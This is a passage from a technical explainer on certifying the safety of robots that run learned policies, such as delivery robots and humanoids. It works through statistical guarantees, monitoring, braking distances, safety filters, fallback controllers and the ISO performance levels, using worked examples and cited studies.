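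The weak point is the simulator, where people follow ORCA (Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance), an algorithm in which each person picks a velocity that avoids the others and expects them to do the same. Huang and colleagues used ORCA both to calibrate the robot and to test it, which they suggest is why a single round was enough. They expect real people to require more rounds, but none took part. Extra rounds with the same simulated people would not show how the robot handles someone who does not follow ORCA, such as a child chasing a ball. The guarantee can also fail when the radii leave no room for any path. The robot then follows an old plan, and if it does so for more than five steps, the guarantee no longer holds.

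### Measuring the reaction and repeating

An operator could instead deploy the robot, measure how people respond, recalculate the radius and repeat until it stops changing. Binny and Dixit (2025) show in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that this process converges to a single stable state if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the behaviour of everyone involved shifts when the radius changes, and the second is how much the calculated radius shifts when that behaviour changes. With a product of 0.5, a 40 cm change in the radius leads to further changes of at most 20, then 10, then 5 cm. If the product is above 1, the changes may grow.

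To damp the swings, Binny and Dixit move the radius only part of the way to its new value each time. They tested the method on simulated vehicles that avoid each other, with no real people and no physical robots. The same total number of calibration runs was either used at once or spread over several rounds:

| Calibration | Collisions, two vehicles | Successful runs, two vehicles | Collisions, three vehicles | Successful runs, three vehicles |
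|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 57% | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Once | 0% | 90.5% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated | 0.5% | 96.5% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated, with the forecaster retrained | 1.5% | 97% | 0% | 97% |

With two vehicles, calibrating only once made the robot too cautious, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three, the calibration was too optimistic, and 40% of positions fell outside the predicted regions when the target was 10%. Since we can't tell in advance which way the calibration will err, adding some extra margin won't fix it. Repeating the calibration cut the share of positions outside the regions to 11%, and retraining the forecaster as well cut it to 7%. The differences in collisions between the calibrated versions are too small to rank them, since 0.5% in the two-vehicle test is one run in 200.

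In the three-vehicle test, the repeated method met its stopping rule after four rounds, but when Binny and Dixit let it continue, the regions started to change again. An operator who had stopped at that point would have issued a certificate for a state that did not last. Even when the process does converge, the guarantee applies only to the final state, so it does not protect people who meet the robot during earlier rounds.

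### Limiting the reaction in advance

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want every round to be safe, including the first. They begin with a radius so large that it would be adequate for any policy the robot might use. After each batch of runs they calculate the radius q that the current policy needs, and then add an allowance for the next policy:

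new radius = q + β × (largest change in the robot's commands)

The constant β is the most that people's paths can shift per unit of change in the robot's commands. Using it replaces people's unknown reaction with a worst case, just as a structural engineer designs for the heaviest load.

The change in commands depends on the new radius, which is what the formula is supposed to deliver. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues get round this with a second constant, κ, which combines β with the planner's own sensitivity to the radius. If q is no larger than the old radius r, the new one is

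(q + κr) / (1 + κ)

With an old radius of 2 metres, a q of 1 metre and a κ of 0.25, the new radius is 1.2 metres. This makes the robot less cautious, but not by as much as the data seem to permit. A proof that the sequence converges requires κ to be below 1/3.

In a simulated encounter between a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round, the radius settled at about 0.78 metres and the pedestrian stayed within the predicted region often enough to meet the 90% target. When the researchers left out the allowance, that share fell almost to zero in the early rounds, which is the clearest demonstration of how badly an ordinary guarantee can fail. However, the pedestrian's reaction came from an equation that moved them away from the car by an amount that decreased smoothly with distance.

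A second simulation, with one drone flying among five others, gives the method weaker support. The radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1, but no collisions occurred with any of the methods compared, and the researchers set κ to 0.6, a value the convergence proof does not cover.

Nobody has a value of β for real pedestrians, and a useful one may not exist. The theorem requires small changes in the robot's movement to cause proportionally small changes in people's paths. A pedestrian who meets a robot head-on has to pass on the left or the right, and a few centimetres in the robot's position could decide which. Likewise, the bus driver in Tallinn either brakes or doesn't. Where people make choices like these, a β large enough to be correct would keep the robot metres away from everyone.

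The method also needs many runs to certify that harm is rare. With n runs per round, it can only certify a miss probability above √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which is 3.9% for 1,000 runs and 95% confidence. Reaching 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million runs after every update, or 205 years of the invented fleet's trips. The counting rule that Cherenson and Panagou use would cut this to 30,000 runs. Each update also has its own 5% chance of a wrong limit, so a company that updates weekly and wants 95% confidence for the whole year could allow only a 0.1% chance per update.

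### Crowds unlike the ones in training

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, as when a football match ends. Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, trained a policy among 20 simulated pedestrians and then changed how the crowd moved. The policy's collision rate was 2.2% with the crowd behaviour it was trained on, but rose to 13.3% when people merged into a narrow stream, 21.4% when they crossed the robot's route as a group, and 24.3% when most of them sped up partway through. These are harsh tests, with some pedestrians walking at 1.8 m/s around a robot limited to about 1 m/s. But the policy was continuously recalibrating its margins, and it did better than the existing policies in the comparison.

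Even with recalibration, the regions around the forecasts contained the pedestrian only about 80% of the time in the crossing crowd, against a target of 90%. Part of the reason is a deliberate cap on the regions' size, without which the robot might have had nowhere to go. Li and colleagues also ran the policy on a physical robot but give no success or collision figures for those runs.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, are more explicit about what continuous recalibration can promise. Their theorem limits the share of moments, over a long period, at which the robot is closer to somebody than it should be. That share is at most

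δ + r_T + the share of moments at which the robot overlooked someone or had no certified action available

where δ is the target and r_T is a correction that shrinks as the number of moments T grows. Counting the moments without a certified action is honest, since many safety arguments simply assume that braking is always safe. But r_T shrinks very slowly. If the tuning constant in it is 1, it is roughly 1.57/ln T. For a delivery robot making ten decisions a second, that is 16 percentage points after one trip and still 8 points after a year of 20 trips a day.

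In simulation, the robot collided in at most one of ten trials in each of nine settings. With so few trials, even a setting with no collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of 26%. When Guo and colleagues reran one of the settings for another comparison, the robot collided twice instead of once. They also ran the system on a four-legged robot, but again published no numerical results.

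Another drawback of a guarantee about the long-run share of moments is that it allows failures to be concentrated in a short period. If the target is 5%, the robot could come too close to people throughout the twenty minutes when a school lets out and still meet the target by keeping its distance the rest of the day.

### Risks that the average conceals

Suppose that each trip involves one close encounter, and that 1% of these are with people who can't move aside in time. If their risk is 50 times the usual one, the average is

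0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 1.49

times the usual risk. The average rises by only about half, which is easy to mistake for bad luck or bad weather. If the fleet's overall rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, the rate for most people is about 1 in 14,900, and for the exposed group it is about 1 in 300.

The operator would struggle to notice a fiftyfold risk in the exposed group. In 30,000 trips one would expect about three harm events, with only one in that group, and a single case is too little evidence to infer such a risk.

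A limit on average harm also limits the harm to each group, because the harm within a group can't exceed the total. Dividing the average limit by the group's share of encounters gives the group's limit. For a group that makes up 1% of encounters, a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 1 in 100, which is valid but higher than any city council should accept.

A guarantee for the group needs data on that group. To show a rate of harm below 1 in 10,000 for people who account for 1% of encounters, the fleet needs 30,000 harmless encounters with them, which means 3 million trips and four years instead of 15 days. Adding more groups increases the data needed much less than a group's rarity does. To be 95% confident about ten groups at once, the analyst can allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 53,000 per group.

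Cherenson and Panagou calculate separate limits in this way for classes of robots that work together, such as ground vehicles and drones. An engineer knows which class a robot belongs to, but a delivery robot would have to detect that somebody is deaf or has poor balance. Its operator would also have to store that information about strangers who never agreed to it.

Staged trials with volunteers avoid both the wait and the privacy problem. Three thousand harmless encounters with wheelchair users would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 for them, and a company could arrange that many in a few months. But volunteers know they are in a trial and will probably watch the robot more closely than people on their way home. A limit from staged encounters is therefore likely to be too low, though it would still be much better than the 1 in 100 implied by the average.

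### New places and seasons

The simplest protection against changed conditions is to declare where the certificate applies and keep the robot there. A declaration might cover five named districts, temperatures above freezing and pavements at least two metres wide. The robot or its operator must be able to check each condition. A limit on "unusual lighting" is useless if neither can tell when the lighting is unusual. The declaration also covers only what its writers thought of, and few would have listed an illuminated advertisement near a traffic signal before the Tallinn crash.

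A certificate can allow for changes in the mix of conditions within its declared limits if it states how large those changes can be. Suppose it rained on 10% of the test trips and rains on 30% of the trips in November, and nothing else changes. No situation is then more than three times as common as before, so the harm rate can't have more than tripled, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 10,000. An operator could issue the certificate with this factor already included and check the weather records each month.

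Allowing at most 1% of trips to be of a new kind can permit a larger rise in harm than allowing a factor of three, even though it sounds stricter. If every one of those new trips ended in harm, the rate would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. Majumdar and colleagues' guarantee for thicker cylinders also allows for change, and all such guarantees require someone to know the size of the change in advance.

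No multiplier can cover a condition that was absent from the test trips. If none of them took place in snow, for example, the first snowy trip makes snow infinitely more common than before. The company can keep the robots indoors when it snows, or collect trips in snow and treat them as a separate group.

### Software updates

A new software release is a new policy, so strictly it starts with no evidence. The invented fleet needs 15 days of harmless trips to certify a limit of 1 in 10,000. A company that updates its software every two weeks would therefore never have a valid certificate at that limit for the version it is running.

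When a software update makes only a limited change, engineers can reuse some of the old evidence. Suppose the new release alters how the robot behaves at one type of crossing. Engineers can run it on the recorded sensor data from the last 30,000 trips and compare its commands with those of the old release. If the commands are identical throughout a trip, people would have had nothing new to react to and the trip would have ended the same way, so the evidence from that trip still applies.

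If the commands differ on 1% of trips, only those trips need new tests. If 300 of them cause no harm, the harm rate on such trips is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. They then add at most 1% × 1%, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate. Adding this to the old release's limit of 1 in 10,000 gives a limit of 2 in 10,000 for the new release. Confidence drops to 90% because either of the two 95% limits could be wrong. The company could collect the 300 trips in a day by deliberately sending robots through the affected crossings, provided it chooses the crossings and hours in the same proportions as ordinary deliveries.

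The comparison doesn't help once the robot acts differently from how it did in the recording, because the recording doesn't show how people would have responded. It also fails for a retrained network, because retraining will change nearly every command slightly. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' allowance is meant for such small changes, but it needs the missing β, so for now certification has to start again after retraining.

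### Monitoring and expiry

Once the robots are in service, the operator will want to check every day whether the certificate still holds. An ordinary test repeated daily will eventually give a false alarm. A *sequential* test avoids this by keeping a running score. To monitor a limit of 1 in 10,000 against a suspected rate of 3 in 10,000, the operator starts with a score of 1, triples it after each harm event, and multiplies it by 0.9997/0.9999 after each harmless trip. A day of 2,000 harmless trips lowers the score by about a third.

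If the true rate is within the limit, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the underlying inequality in 1939. The trips don't have to be alike or independent, as long as each trip's chance of harm, given everything that has happened before it, is no more than 1 in 10,000.

The test is reliable but slow. If the rate has risen to 3 in 10,000, the alarm takes about two weeks on average, and about eight harm events occur in the meantime. Near misses give a faster signal. If the robot normally brakes within 20 cm of a person on one trip in 200 and that rate doubles, a similar score raises the alarm within about a day. This alarm doesn't prove that more people are getting hurt, but it shows that the conditions or the robot have changed, which is reason enough to investigate.

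After a long period without harm, the score is slow to respond to a later deterioration. A month without harm lowers it to about six millionths, and it has to rise from there before it can trigger an alarm. The operator can limit this delay by restarting the score every month, but the alarm threshold then has to rise from 20 to 240 to keep the chance of a false alarm in a year below 5%.

An alarm should suspend the certificate. So should a retrained policy, a different sensor or a move outside the declared limits, and in those cases the operator shouldn't wait for the score to change. The certificate also needs an expiry date, since pavements and habits change too slowly to set off an alarm. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, a month would be generous. The fleet collects enough trips for a new certificate every 15 days, so the operator has little reason to rely on an old one.

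Expiry restricts how low a risk limit trip counts can support. If the company retrains its policy every month, it never has more than 60,000 trips with the same software, so the lowest limit it can establish is 3/60,000, or 1 in 20,000. That would still allow about 36 harm events a year. Establishing a limit of 1 in a million would take four years of trips with one unchanged policy, while the seasons change and people get used to the robots.

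## What can be guaranteed by the robot's physical design and safety controls?

Another way to provide assurance is to limit the harm a robot can do, whatever its policy outputs. A newly retrained policy has no record of trips, but the robot that runs it still weighs 35 kg, and a separate controller can still limit its speed to 1.5 m/s. These limits apply from the first trip and after every software update, because engineers derive them from masses, speeds and braking distances that they can measure in a workshop.

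### Weight, speed and padding

Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into dummies of an adult and of a child aged three to five. The robot weighed 60 kg alone and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. At 3.1 m/s, the child's chance of serious injury from a blow to the chest was 32% without the passenger and 51% with one. At 1.0 and 1.5 m/s, the child had no significant risk of serious head or chest injury, but the adult had a 15% chance of a broken shin at 1.5 m/s.

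The relevant speed is the robot's speed relative to the person. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.6 m/s meet at 3.1 m/s, the highest speed in the tests.

Making the robot lighter often does little to reduce head injuries. The energy available to deform two colliding bodies is ½μv², where v is the speed at which they meet and μ is mM/(m + M) for masses m and M. For a child's head of 2.7 kg, μ is 2.51 kg with a 35 kg robot and 2.65 kg with a 133 kg robot. At the same speed, the heavier robot puts only about 6% more energy into the collision, ignoring the neck. In simulations by Paez-Granados and Billard, mass hardly affected head injuries above 20 kg, and the risk dropped a lot only below 10 kg. Halving the speed, by contrast, cuts the energy to a quarter.

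Standards for industrial arms that share a workspace with people restrict speed so that the force of a contact stays below a pain threshold. If the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

F = v · √(μk)

If the delivery robot hits a standing 75 kg adult at full speed, and the contact stiffness is 10,000 newtons per metre, the peak force is about 730 newtons. Padding that cuts the stiffness to a quarter halves the force, but it has to compress by 15 cm instead of 7. Limiting the motors' force stops the robot from continuing to push after the initial impact, but does little to reduce the first peak, which comes from the robot's momentum.

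None of this covers injuries from falling after a collision. In the crash tests, the adult dummy's head hit the ground hard enough to cause a serious injury in one of three falls, and the child dummy's in seven of fourteen, regardless of the robot's speed. Dummies don't put out their hands, so these figures are probably too high for a healthy adult, though they may not be for a frail one.

### How far ahead must the robot see?

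Avoiding contact altogether takes distance. Suppose the delivery robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 2 m/s². At 1.5 m/s it travels 0.30 metres before the brakes act and 0.56 metres while they do, so it stops in 0.86 metres. That takes 0.95 seconds, during which a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers 1.52 metres. The robot therefore has to detect the person at 2.38 metres, before any allowance for sensor error. For a robot speed v, braking b, reaction time τ and a person's speed V, the *protective distance* is

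vτ + v²/(2b) + V · (τ + v/b)

| Robot's speed | Its own stopping distance | Protective distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.86 m | 2.38 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.45 m | 1.57 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.16 m | 0.88 m |
| 0.17 m/s | 0.04 m | 0.50 m |

The 1.6 m/s is the walking speed that ISO 13855 prescribes for placing protective sensors around machines, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. Some people on a pavement move faster. A child running at 3 m/s would need 3.7 metres, and a cyclist at 5 m/s would need 5.6 metres.

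In the last row of the table, the robot would have to slow to 0.17 m/s to pass within half a metre of somebody, and it couldn't move at all within 32 cm. It would hardly ever reach its destination on a busy pavement two metres wide. An operator can reduce the required distance by assuming that people who walk past won't suddenly turn into the robot's path, but then the guarantee depends on predicting how people move.

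### A stop that does not depend on the policy

A *safety function* is a separate control, such as an emergency stop triggered by a scanner, meant to prevent harm whatever the policy does. Its sensor detects the person, its controller evaluates the signal, and its switch or brake stops the machine. In a warehouse vehicle, the sensor is typically a laser scanner that sweeps a flat plane near the floor, tests itself continuously, and stops the vehicle if anything enters the protected area or the scanner develops a fault. The policy has no connection through which it could cancel the stop.

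Engineers can calculate how often such a chain fails, because its parts are simple and manufacturers know how they wear out. Ding and colleagues cite a reference design by Siemens, their employer, in which an emergency-stop button triggers a fail-safe controller that cuts the power through two heavy-duty switches. Either switch can cut the power alone, and the controller checks both. The calculated rate of dangerous failures is 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The invented fleet drives 1,000 hours a day, so at that rate it would have a dangerous emergency-stop failure about once in 370 years, which is too rare for any count of trips to establish.

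But the figure covers only failures to respond to a signal. A scanner that works perfectly can't detect a child behind a parked van, and one that sweeps a plane at ankle height may miss a handbag strap or the edge of a kerb. Outdoors, rain and low sun also cause false alarms. Ding and colleagues also gave their robot a laser-based obstacle stop but left it out of the safety argument because nobody had established its failure rate or shown that it was independent of the rest of the robot.

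### Correcting the policy's actions

An emergency stop halts the robot completely, often when a small correction would be enough. A *safety filter* checks each action the policy proposes and replaces it only if necessary.

One way to build a filter is with a *control barrier function*. The engineer chooses a function h of the robot's situation x that is positive when the situation is safe and zero at the edge of safety, such as the gap to the nearest obstacle minus half a metre. At every step, the filter accepts only actions that satisfy

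h(next x) − h(x) ≥ −γ · h(x)

for a constant γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.1, h can lose at most a tenth of its value per step, so it shrinks towards zero without ever becoming negative. If the policy's action violates the condition, the filter takes the nearest action that satisfies it. Suppose the robot is heading for a lamp post with h at 0.6 metres. The policy asks for 1.5 m/s. A tenth of h is 6 cm, so at ten decisions a second the filter allows 0.6 m/s.

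The condition is useful only if the robot can always satisfy it. With γ = 0.1, the slowdown never requires more than 1.5 m/s², which the brakes can deliver. With γ = 0.2, the filter would let the robot keep its full speed until h was 0.75 metres and would then require 3 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. The underlying theory goes back to a 1942 theorem by the mathematician Nagumo, which Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) restate in *To Do or Not to Do*. Under this theorem, a system can stay inside a region if, at every point on the boundary, it can move inward or along the edge.

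*Reachability analysis*, the method behind Hsu and colleagues' estimate of danger, calculates the safe region instead of relying on the engineer's choice of h. It assigns each situation x a value V(x), the smallest gap to an obstacle that would ever occur if the robot acted as well as it could and everything outside its control went as badly as possible. The situation is safe if V(x) is positive. For a robot that drives towards a wall and whose brakes act instantly, V is the current gap minus the braking distance, v²/(2b), so at 1.5 m/s the robot must brake by the time it is 56 cm from the wall. The filter doesn't have to override the policy until V is nearly zero.

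The calculation becomes impossible for complicated bodies. A grid with 100 values for each of four quantities has 10⁸ points, which a computer can handle. A humanoid with 29 joints has 58 quantities, a position and a speed for each joint, so a grid with 100 values for each would have 10¹¹⁶ points.

Both methods need a model of how the robot moves, and reachability also needs a worst-case assumption about how everything around the robot behaves. If wet leaves cut the braking to 1 m/s², a robot that starts braking 2.38 metres from an approaching pedestrian will still be moving at about 0.9 m/s when the pedestrian reaches it. The proof assumes braking of 2 m/s², so it no longer applies. The remedy is to assume the worst braking anyone has measured, which raises the protective distance to 4.1 metres. Ahmed and colleagues try to do without a model of the motion by keeping a robot arm in positions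 from which its policy can recognise the target. That raised a real arm's success rate in uncluttered scenes from 55–70% to about 85%. The arm still failed about 15% of the time, which is far from a guarantee, and those failures had nothing to do with people.

A missed detection is worse than a bad estimate of how well the robot brakes. The filter calculates h from the obstacles it has detected, so if the camera misses a pedestrian, it allows even actions that would hit them. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) point out in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that existing filters assume the robot knows its situation perfectly, or with an error of known size.

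In *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, Du, Kim and Lyu (2026) try to supply that size by training a network to draw ellipses that should contain each obstacle with 95% confidence. A barrier condition keeps the robot out of the ellipses, so it can't be more reliable than they are. In simulated rooms with a sofa and a chair, the ellipses contained at least 95% of the obstacles' points at 98.3% of the steps. A typical run of 400 steps would still have about seven steps with poorer coverage. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 88% of 50 runs, compared with 76% for an earlier method that draws a single ellipse. Du and colleagues don't separate collisions from timeouts, so some of the other runs may only have run out of time.

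### At rest before contact

A filter can guarantee *passive safety*, which means that the robot is at rest before any contact occurs. It can't guarantee that the robot will never touch anyone, because a person can walk into it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves passive safety with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Under its condition, a robot that can't accelerate further may continue only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than the protective distance above, and otherwise it brakes.

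The proof covers curved paths as well as straight ones and all values of speed, braking and reaction time. It assumes nothing about people except a top speed. Unlike most statistical guarantees, it therefore holds however pedestrians react to the robot. As Mitsch and colleagues note, though, a proof can't show that its model is realistic.

Passive safety also permits a robot to stop in a terrible place. A robot that halts in front of a bus is passively safe, and so is one that blocks a kerb ramp while a wheelchair user waits in the road. Mitsch and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, *passive friendly safety*, which leaves others enough room to stop. It adds

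V²/(2b₀) + τ₀V

to the distance, where V is now the speed of the other party, b₀ its braking and τ₀ its reaction time. For a bus at 50 km/h whose driver takes a second to react and brakes at a gentle 2 m/s², this comes to 62 metres. The bus and the robot together cover another 14 metres while the robot stops, so the robot would have to see the bus from 76 metres away.

The choice of b₀ protects the bus passengers. A driver who brakes as hard as possible needs less room to stop, but braking that hard made people fall in Tallinn. A robot that left room for gentler braking would have stayed off the crossing even if it had misread the light, provided that it had detected the bus. To detect the bus in time, the robot needs a sensor with a range far longer than 2.4 metres. It also has to check for the bus before it leaves the kerb, because stopping halfway across is no longer a safe response.

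### Backup plans, with statistics for the rest

A proof can cover braking and geometry but not a camera's mistakes. A sensible approach is to have a fallback controller handle whatever engineers can model, and to estimate statistically how often perception or the fallback fails.

Sinha and colleagues did this for a simulated aircraft that taxied by camera. In 20 runs without protection, rain began after 20 seconds, the camera-based position estimates went wrong, and the aircraft left the runway every time. Their controller always keeps a plan ready for reaching a *recovery set*, a group of situations in which the vehicle can stay safe without its learned perception. An alarm, calibrated on trial runs with conformal prediction, triggers the plan when the estimates become unreliable. The plan and alarm together guarantee that the vehicle stays within its limits for a whole run with probability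 at least 1 − δ. The number of trial runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the perception network. For the delivery robot, the recovery set would include standing still on a wide pavement but not on a crossing.

If contact with a moving robot can happen only when perception misses somebody without an alarm or when the brakes fail, the contact rate is at most the sum of those two failure rates. This limit holds whether or not the failures are independent, whereas multiplying the rates would require independence. The brakes are easy to test because a rig that makes one stop every ten seconds completes 3 million in about a year. If none fails, that is enough to support a limit of one failure in a million stops.

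Misses are harder to measure, but analysts can count them without anyone getting hurt, because most people the robot overlooks walk past unharmed. Reviewers can find misses in recordings, using a second sensor as a check. The evidence also still partly applies under a new policy, as long as the sensors and detector stay the same and the robot encounters similar situations. Showing a limit of one undetected miss in 20,000 trips would still take 60,000 trips without one. Counting misses, like counting near misses, also doesn't by itself lower the limit on harm.

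*Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learned policy and a fallback can share control. A network proposes a plan for the next 10 or 20 steps, and a filter simulates it. The filter accepts the plan if it violates no constraint, ends in a region where a simple controller is known to be safe, and scores no worse, or only slightly worse, than the stored backup on the control objective. Otherwise the robot follows the backup, which is the previous plan minus its first step, with one step of the simple controller added at the end. If the first plan was safe, the robot always has a safe backup, however bad the network's proposals are.

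Clement and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadcopter, a chain of masses, a vehicle among obstacles and a robot arm. Without the filter, the policies violated constraints in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs. With it, none of the twelve policies violated a constraint in 3,000 runs each. The filter accepted 97.2% to 99.1% of proposals on average, and each decision took less than half a millisecond, compared with 12 to 35 milliseconds for a conventional optimiser. They also computed a statistical certificate, which for the arm gives 95% confidence that the filter accepts at least 94.3% of proposals on average. The safety guarantee comes from the proof rather than this certificate, which covers only how often the network's proposals can be used.

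That proof holds only for a perfect model, and the simulated machines matched their models exactly. It doesn't extend to noisy measurements, and Clement and colleagues leave physical robots to future work. The obstacles were also stationary, and a pedestrian stepping off the kerb may make a previously safe backup plan unsafe. Passive safety addresses this problem because braking immediately remains a valid backup as long as nobody moves faster than the speed assumed when setting the safety distance.

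*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes a wrapper that needs no model of the machine and switches between a trained policy and a fallback known to reach the goal. The trained policy acts when the critic's estimate of future return exceeds the best value so far by a fixed amount. It also acts at random times, with a probability that fades over time. Because the estimate has an upper bound, it can improve by that amount only a finite number of times. Eventually the fallback takes over permanently, so the combination reaches the goal whenever the fallback would.

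With well-trained policies and one of the more cautious settings, the share of 100 simulated runs that ended at the goal and the average score were:

| Task | Trained policy | Fallback | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 77%, −341 | 100%, −373 | 100%, −203 |
| Cart with a pole | 92%, −625 | 100%, −763 | 100%, −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | 100%, −539 | 100%, −660 | 100%, −498 |

The mixture outscored both of its parts, but the theorem guarantees only that it will reach the goal eventually, which can take a long time. If the critic's estimate for the pendulum starts at −300 and has a ceiling of 0, the step of 0.0155 that Malaniya and colleagues used allows over 19,000 records, although a run lasts only 200 steps. In another task, a mobile robot could collect a treasure on its way to the goal. With a setting that trusted the trained policy more, the robot reached the goal in only 6% of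 runs, which does not contradict the theorem.

A robot can reach its goal and still do harm on the way. The underwater vehicle was supposed to avoid a contaminated zone. With a poorly trained policy, the wrapper at the same cautious setting still reached the goal every time, but its average score was −1,889, against −660 for the fallback alone. Malaniya and colleagues state that the wrapper does not prevent constraint violations. For the delivery company, the wrapper would help ensure that parcels arrive, but something else would have to protect pedestrians.

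### Robots that have to balance

Nearly everything so far depends on the robot being safe once it stops. When the power is cut, a wheeled robot stays where it is, even if its computer has crashed, but a walking humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person whose approach triggered the stop. To be safe, the humanoid has to stay upright, which requires working motors, sensors and software for as long as anyone is near.

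Ding and colleagues surrounded a Unitree G1 humanoid with conventional safety equipment to find out where the usual safety argument no longer holds. A light curtain, which is a row of light beams, guarded the open side of a 3 by 1.5 metre work area, and a fail-safe controller sent the stop command by radio. Established methods apply up to that point. The humanoid then relies on its manufacturer's balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer and has no known failure rate, whereas the Siemens reference design uses two switches whose failure rate is known.

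Stopping is also slow. The robot itself took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, depending partly on its stride, because a robot with one foot in the air has to put it down first. Stopping too abruptly can also make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst total response at about 1.1 seconds with the usual radio delay, during which a person walks 1.8 metres. With the longest delay the system tolerates before it stops automatically, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds and the distance 2 metres. When they cut the radio link in four different ways, three times each, the robot came to a stable stand every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but they are also consistent with a fall in 22% of such stops.

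A humanoid also needs a way to predict whether it can stop safely. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define safe stoppability as the probability that a fixed fallback controller will bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall or collision. They recorded states of a G1 at work, simulated a stop from each, and trained a network to predict the outcome. If the predicted probability of a safe stop is low, the monitor starts the stop early, while it can still succeed.

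On five new recordings from the real robot, the monitor detected 94.1% of the states from which a stop would fail. It also raised false alarms in 30% of the safe states, which would often interrupt the robot's work. Most failures in the simulated tests were upper-body collisions while the legs stood still, so the results provide limited evidence about falls. When the simulated friction varied over a range that included much grippier floors, the share of dangerous states the monitor detected fell from 88.8% to 74.7%.

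With a stricter threshold, the monitor caught over 99% of dangerous states in simulation. Sun and colleagues argue that this satisfies one of the standard reliability levels for safety functions. The result doesn't show that, because those levels concern how often the whole function fails, including its sensors, computer and fallback controller, and the 99% is the accuracy of one component on simulated states. Five months later, Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, wrote that the monitor doesn't by itself provide a certifiable argument.

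Researchers have worked since the early 2000s on predicting falls, on recovery steps, and on ways to spread the impact over several contacts when a fall is unavoidable. According to Ding and colleagues, this research aims to keep the robot upright or to limit the damage from a fall, and none of it certifies that the robot will come to a stop. A robot that falls in a way that protects its own joints may still land on a toddler.

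For now, the dependable measures are physical. People can stay farther from the robot than it can reach when it topples, which works behind a fence but hardly at all in a kitchen. The robot can also sit or kneel before anyone comes close, so that it won't fall if it loses power, or its makers can put the upper body on a heavy wheeled base. A robot on such a base can't climb stairs, but it stays upright without power, as ordinary emergency stops assume it will. A standard for robots that balance is still in draft.

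## What do safety standards and laws require before deployment?

In most cases, the manufacturer itself decides whether a machine is safe enough to sell. It has to follow the procedure described in ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety. Engineers begin by considering how people will use the machine and how they might misuse it, for example by letting a child ride on it. They then list the hazards and estimate how severe and how likely the harm from each one is. If a risk is too high, they first change the design, perhaps by lowering the top speed. If that isn't enough, they add safeguards, such as a scanner that triggers a stop. Warnings and instructions come last because they don't protect people who haven't read them, such as pedestrians.

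### How reliable must a safety function be?

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sets how reliable a safety function must be based on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they can usually get out of the way. The delivery robot could knock over an old person and break a hip, and people are around it all day. The standard therefore requires *performance level* d if people can step aside when the robot approaches at walking pace, and level e, the highest, if they can't, as with a toddler or someone using a walking frame.

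Each level stands for a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to respond. IEC 61508 and related standards use *safety integrity levels* (SIL) for the same purpose. The last column applies the rates to the invented fleet, which drives 1,000 hours a day:

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | SIL | Average time between failures in the fleet |
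|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | 10 to 100 days |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 100 to 333 days |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 333 days to 2.7 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 2.7 to 27 years |
| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 3 | more than 27 years |

Engineers calculate the rate from the parts and how they are connected. A single switch that fails dangerously an average of once every 100 years has a rate of 1/(100 × 8,760), or 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which reaches only level c. Level d usually takes a redundant design such as the Siemens emergency stop, in which the controller can detect one switch's failure before the other fails.

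For half-hour trips, level d means one failure in 2 to 20 million trips. The robot's injury rate can be lower, because a failed stop hurts nobody if no one is in the way. It can also be far higher, because the failure rate leaves out people whom a working detector overlooks. A buyer could easily confuse the two rates. One such miss in 20,000 trips is a hundred times the highest failure rate that level d allows. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards of this kind. Even a level e emergency stop would not have kept the robot in Tallinn from crossing on red, because a red light doesn't trigger an emergency stop.

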